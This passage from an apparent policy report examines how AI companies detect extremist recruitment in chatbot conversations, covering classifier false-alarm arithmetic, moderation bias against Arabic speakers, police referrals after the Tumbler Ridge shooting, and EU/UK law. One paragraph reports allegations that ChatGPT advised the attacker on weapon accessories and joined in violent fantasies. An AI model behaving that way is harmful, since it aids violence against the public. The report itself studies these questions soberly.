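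The characters scored well, with medians of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and none of the models refused. The typical character's ideological score varied little across topics and settings, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the average. Arguments made the extreme characters more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of their replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

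Olejnik concludes that an account deserves scrutiny if its position and rhetoric hardly vary between contexts. This is plausible, since people get tired, change the subject and make jokes. But the experiment had no human comparison group, so it didn't test whether such consistency is more common among machines than among people. A devoted activist may also give much the same answer to everything. The replies were also short, in English and about politics, with no attempt to recruit anyone.

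Another reason for caution is that the character most like a recruiter, a far-right one who was empathetic and analytical, was the least consistent of the eight. Its scores varied by about 23% of their average. In arguments, 37% to 67% of its replies were extreme, compared with 94% to 97% for an aggressive and sarcastic far-right character. Consistency may therefore be most useful for detecting aggressive accounts, which an ordinary classifier would probably catch anyway.

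### Why most alarms are false

Very few conversations involve recruitment, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month, and users ask for recruitment material in 1,000 of them. A classifier that catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 950 conversations correctly and about 100,000 wrongly.

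| | Seek recruitment material | Do not | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after a second check | About 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |

Of the roughly 101,000 conversations the first check flagged, 950 were flagged correctly, a precision of about 0.9%. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 8,400 hours, or a month's work for more than 50 full-time reviewers. The last row adds a second, independent check that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 1,900 conversations, which one person could read in a month.

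The doubtful part of this calculation is the second check, which has to reject 99% of the innocent conversations that the first check flagged. These are the innocent conversations that look most like recruitment. For example, the first check may flag a novelist's scene because an Islamic State recruiter in it calls on people to join. A second classifier that reads the same scene will probably make the same mistake. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 20,000 would remain and precision would be only 4%.

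Human reviewers aren't fully independent of the software, because they know it has flagged the conversation and may expect to find something. They could also miss the same recruiters the software misses, those who write politely and name no group. A check that uses different evidence, such as a platform's report about where the text appeared, would be more independent.

The number of recruiters is also a guess. If there were 100 instead of 1,000, precision after both checks would fall to about 8%, even though the classifiers would be just as accurate.

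What a company can reasonably do about an alarm depends on how often the alarm is right. One that is right less than 1% of the time could make the model more careful for the rest of a conversation, since this does little harm to an innocent user. One that is right 47% of the time justifies having a person read the conversation, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically and a worse one for giving names to the police.

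### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms affect some groups more than others. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both platforms, commissioned a review from BSR, a human rights consultancy. The review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules.

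BSR found no intentional bias, but several causes of unintentional bias. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts far more actively. Meta did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Its rules on dangerous organisations also drew on American terrorism lists, which affected Arabic speakers more. In one case, a contractor's employee took terms from a US Treasury list that included an armed group named after al-Aqsa, one of Islam's holiest mosques, and blocked the mosque's hashtag.

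Later evidence indicates that the problem continued. Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which Meta had removed or suppressed posts about Israel and Palestine, and 1,049 of them involved peaceful support for Palestinians. It had asked the public for examples, so the figures can't be used to estimate an error rate. In March 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, examined the company's rule on the Arabic word *shaheed*, which is often translated as "martyr" but has several meanings. The Board reported that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. Meta agreed that summer to narrow the rule.

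All of this evidence is about social media, and there is little comparable evidence on chatbots. But a classifier for a chatbot's conversations could easily repeat the mistake, and an overall error rate would hide it. Suppose that 2 million of the 100 million conversations are in Arabic and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of those, against 0.1% of the rest. Arabic speakers would then account for 2% of the conversations and about 9% of the false alarms, while the overall rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.108%. A developer would notice the problem only by measuring the error rate separately for each language, and preferably for each dialect.

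Weak detection also leaves people unprotected. Ayad had the impression that platforms moderated Bengali accounts less than others, which suggests that young Bengali speakers see more of Islamic State's material. If a developer responded to over-flagging in a language by switching the classifier off, it would treat that language's speakers unfairly in a different way, by leaving them less protected from recruitment.

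### Reporting users to the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police. The dispute that followed is about violence rather than recruitment, but a company that detects extremist users also has to decide whether to tell the police.

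OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled the attacker's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed it in June 2025 but did not refer it, because they did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed.

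O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time. The company would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised the Canadian police a direct contact.

Others dispute how obvious the danger was. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that some OpenAI employees saw signs of real violence and urged the company to alert the police. In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described new allegations that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies. The public can't check most of this. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company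 has gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents.

Giansante argues for a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions that may finance terrorism, and health professionals have duties when a patient seriously threatens others. AI companies, however, set their own threshold for reporting and face no penalty for getting it wrong. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

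The comparison with banks supports a more limited duty than it first seems to, because Canadian banks report to a financial intelligence agency, which decides what to pass on to the police. A similar agency for AI companies could filter out false alarms before police visit anyone. A doctor usually knows the patient, but a reviewer at an AI company sees only what a stranger has typed, which may be a novelist's draft.

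Geist (2026) objects that making companies liable for what they fail to report would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch their users more closely. Canada's proposed online safety law, Bill C-34, has made this objection more pressing. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). The Epoch Times' opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that vague duties and heavy penalties could push companies to send false positives to the police, who might then read private conversations without the judge's permission they would normally need. The government's own statement on the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable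 searches among the rights the bill engages.

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida case in which a woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the arrest report states that Anthropic's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office and that a person then reviewed them, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case. The outcome may depend on whether she meant what she wrote. Either way, people who hear of such arrests, including some who would have accepted help, may stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts.

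Hindsight makes the Tumbler Ridge decision look easier than it was, for the same reason that recruits' histories make propaganda look more powerful than it is. Judging OpenAI's old threshold would require knowing how many other accounts worried its reviewers as much but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for the company's own referrals to the police over violence. Publishing that figure and the outcomes of those referrals would do more to settle the dispute than another account of one case.

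OpenAI's policy on referrals would not cover most people who ask for recruitment material, since someone drafting a leaflet rarely poses an imminent risk of harm. The police can still investigate recruiters where recruitment is a crime. Under a policy in force since January, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data in response to a valid legal demand or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

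### Referring users to support

A company can also respond to a worrying conversation by directing the user to help. ChatGPT suggests local crisis services and encourages distressed users to contact professionals or people they trust. In rare cases, OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. As of April 2026, OpenAI also planned to let adults choose someone for it to contact.

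False alarms do much less damage when they only lead to a support message. If the classifier in the example showed one to everyone it flagged, about 100,000 people would see it unnecessarily, and most would ignore it. But some would be right to feel insulted, such as a Muslim who asks what jihad means and gets the number of a deradicalisation programme. The message should therefore respond to what users have said about themselves, and their religion or the topic of their question should not be enough to trigger it.

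Whether such referrals reduce recruitment is uncertain. In 2016 Moonshot and Jigsaw, a Google unit, ran an eight-week trial in which people who searched for Islamic State's material saw advertisements for videos that undermined it. About 320,000 people watched, but viewing figures don't measure whether anybody lost interest in the group. The OSCE brief calls the effectiveness of generative AI in prevention work largely unproven, and warns of legal and ethical risks. Staff at a suicide helpline may also know little about extremism, so developers would need to find services in each country with that expertise.

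Offering support is a poor response to someone who has a weapon and a planned date for an attack, but it suits the far larger number of people who are curious, lonely or angry. A police visit might push them closer to a movement that already tells them the state is their enemy.

### Sharing signals between companies

AI companies can see who asks for a text but not where it is later posted or sent, which platforms can see. Suppose a platform finds five accounts sending similar invitations to teenagers and passes the wording to an AI company. The company might find that one of its users had asked for all five invitations and for drafts in two other languages. A second check needs independent evidence of this kind.

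Most existing arrangements are narrower. GIFCT members can share hashes through its database, and GIFCT (2025) describes sessions in which safety staff from member companies compared threats and ways of handling them. Czerwinsky and Macdonald report that GIFCT set up a Signals Community of Practice in early 2026 to develop a shared understanding of threats within legal and ethical limits. The Frontier Model Forum, which brings together developers of leading models, also shares safety information but does not specialise in terrorism.

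In their October 2026 recommendations, Czerwinsky and Macdonald call for direct channels between AI developers and social media companies. They also want outside researchers and people who work in violence prevention to contribute, partly because small platforms that extremists favour are unlikely to join. They recommend that developers publish information about their tests for extremism in transparency reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

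Heath proposes a more centralised system, in which companies and governments would report terrorists' use of AI to one body that would check the reports and share the results. The Washington Examiner reports that Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has suggested an "AI threat fusion center" because the relevant knowledge is scattered among intelligence agencies, companies and researchers. Heath's version would also cover the methods people use to get around models' safeguards. Companies would learn faster from each other's failures, but a leak would give extremists the same information.

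Sharing information between companies can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a satirist as a recruiter and five others act on the label, he loses six accounts and may not know where to appeal. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing the reason for a suspicion along with the name, and by checking it themselves before acting. Hashes of confirmed propaganda need less caution than information about people, because a hash identifies a file and not its owner.

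### What EU and UK law requires

European law focuses on the platforms where material appears. Since June 2022, services that host users' content in the European Union have had to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order from a national authority. The regulation covers material that solicits people to join in a terrorist group's activities, but only if someone has made it available to the public. It exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism. It does not require companies to monitor everything their users post.

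The EU already has a reporting duty like the one Canadians are debating. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. OpenAI publishes content moderation reports under the same law, which suggests it accepts that the law covers at least some of its services.

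The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to demand access to AI models and impose large fines. However, Heath notes that the code of practice under the Act does not name terrorism as a separate risk. The code lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. The last of these could include a chatbot built to recruit, but a developer could follow the code closely without ever testing for recruitment.

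Britain's Online Safety Act requires social media and search services to assess the risk of terrorist content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know of it. The regulator, Ofcom, has been able to enforce these duties since March 2025, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In 2024 Ofcom said the Act covered chatbots that search the web or let users share what they create with one another. A chatbot that only talked to one person at a time could fall outside it, and early in 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

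Neither the one-hour rule nor the Online Safety Act's removal duty applies to a recruiter who drafts a message with a chatbot and sends it from his own phone through an encrypted service. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 might apply in such a case, because it makes it an offence to fail, without reasonable excuse, to disclose information that one knows or believes could help prevent an act of terrorism. That duty could apply to an AI company's employee who reads a flagged conversation about an attack, but an employee who reads a request for a leaflet would seldom know enough for it to apply.
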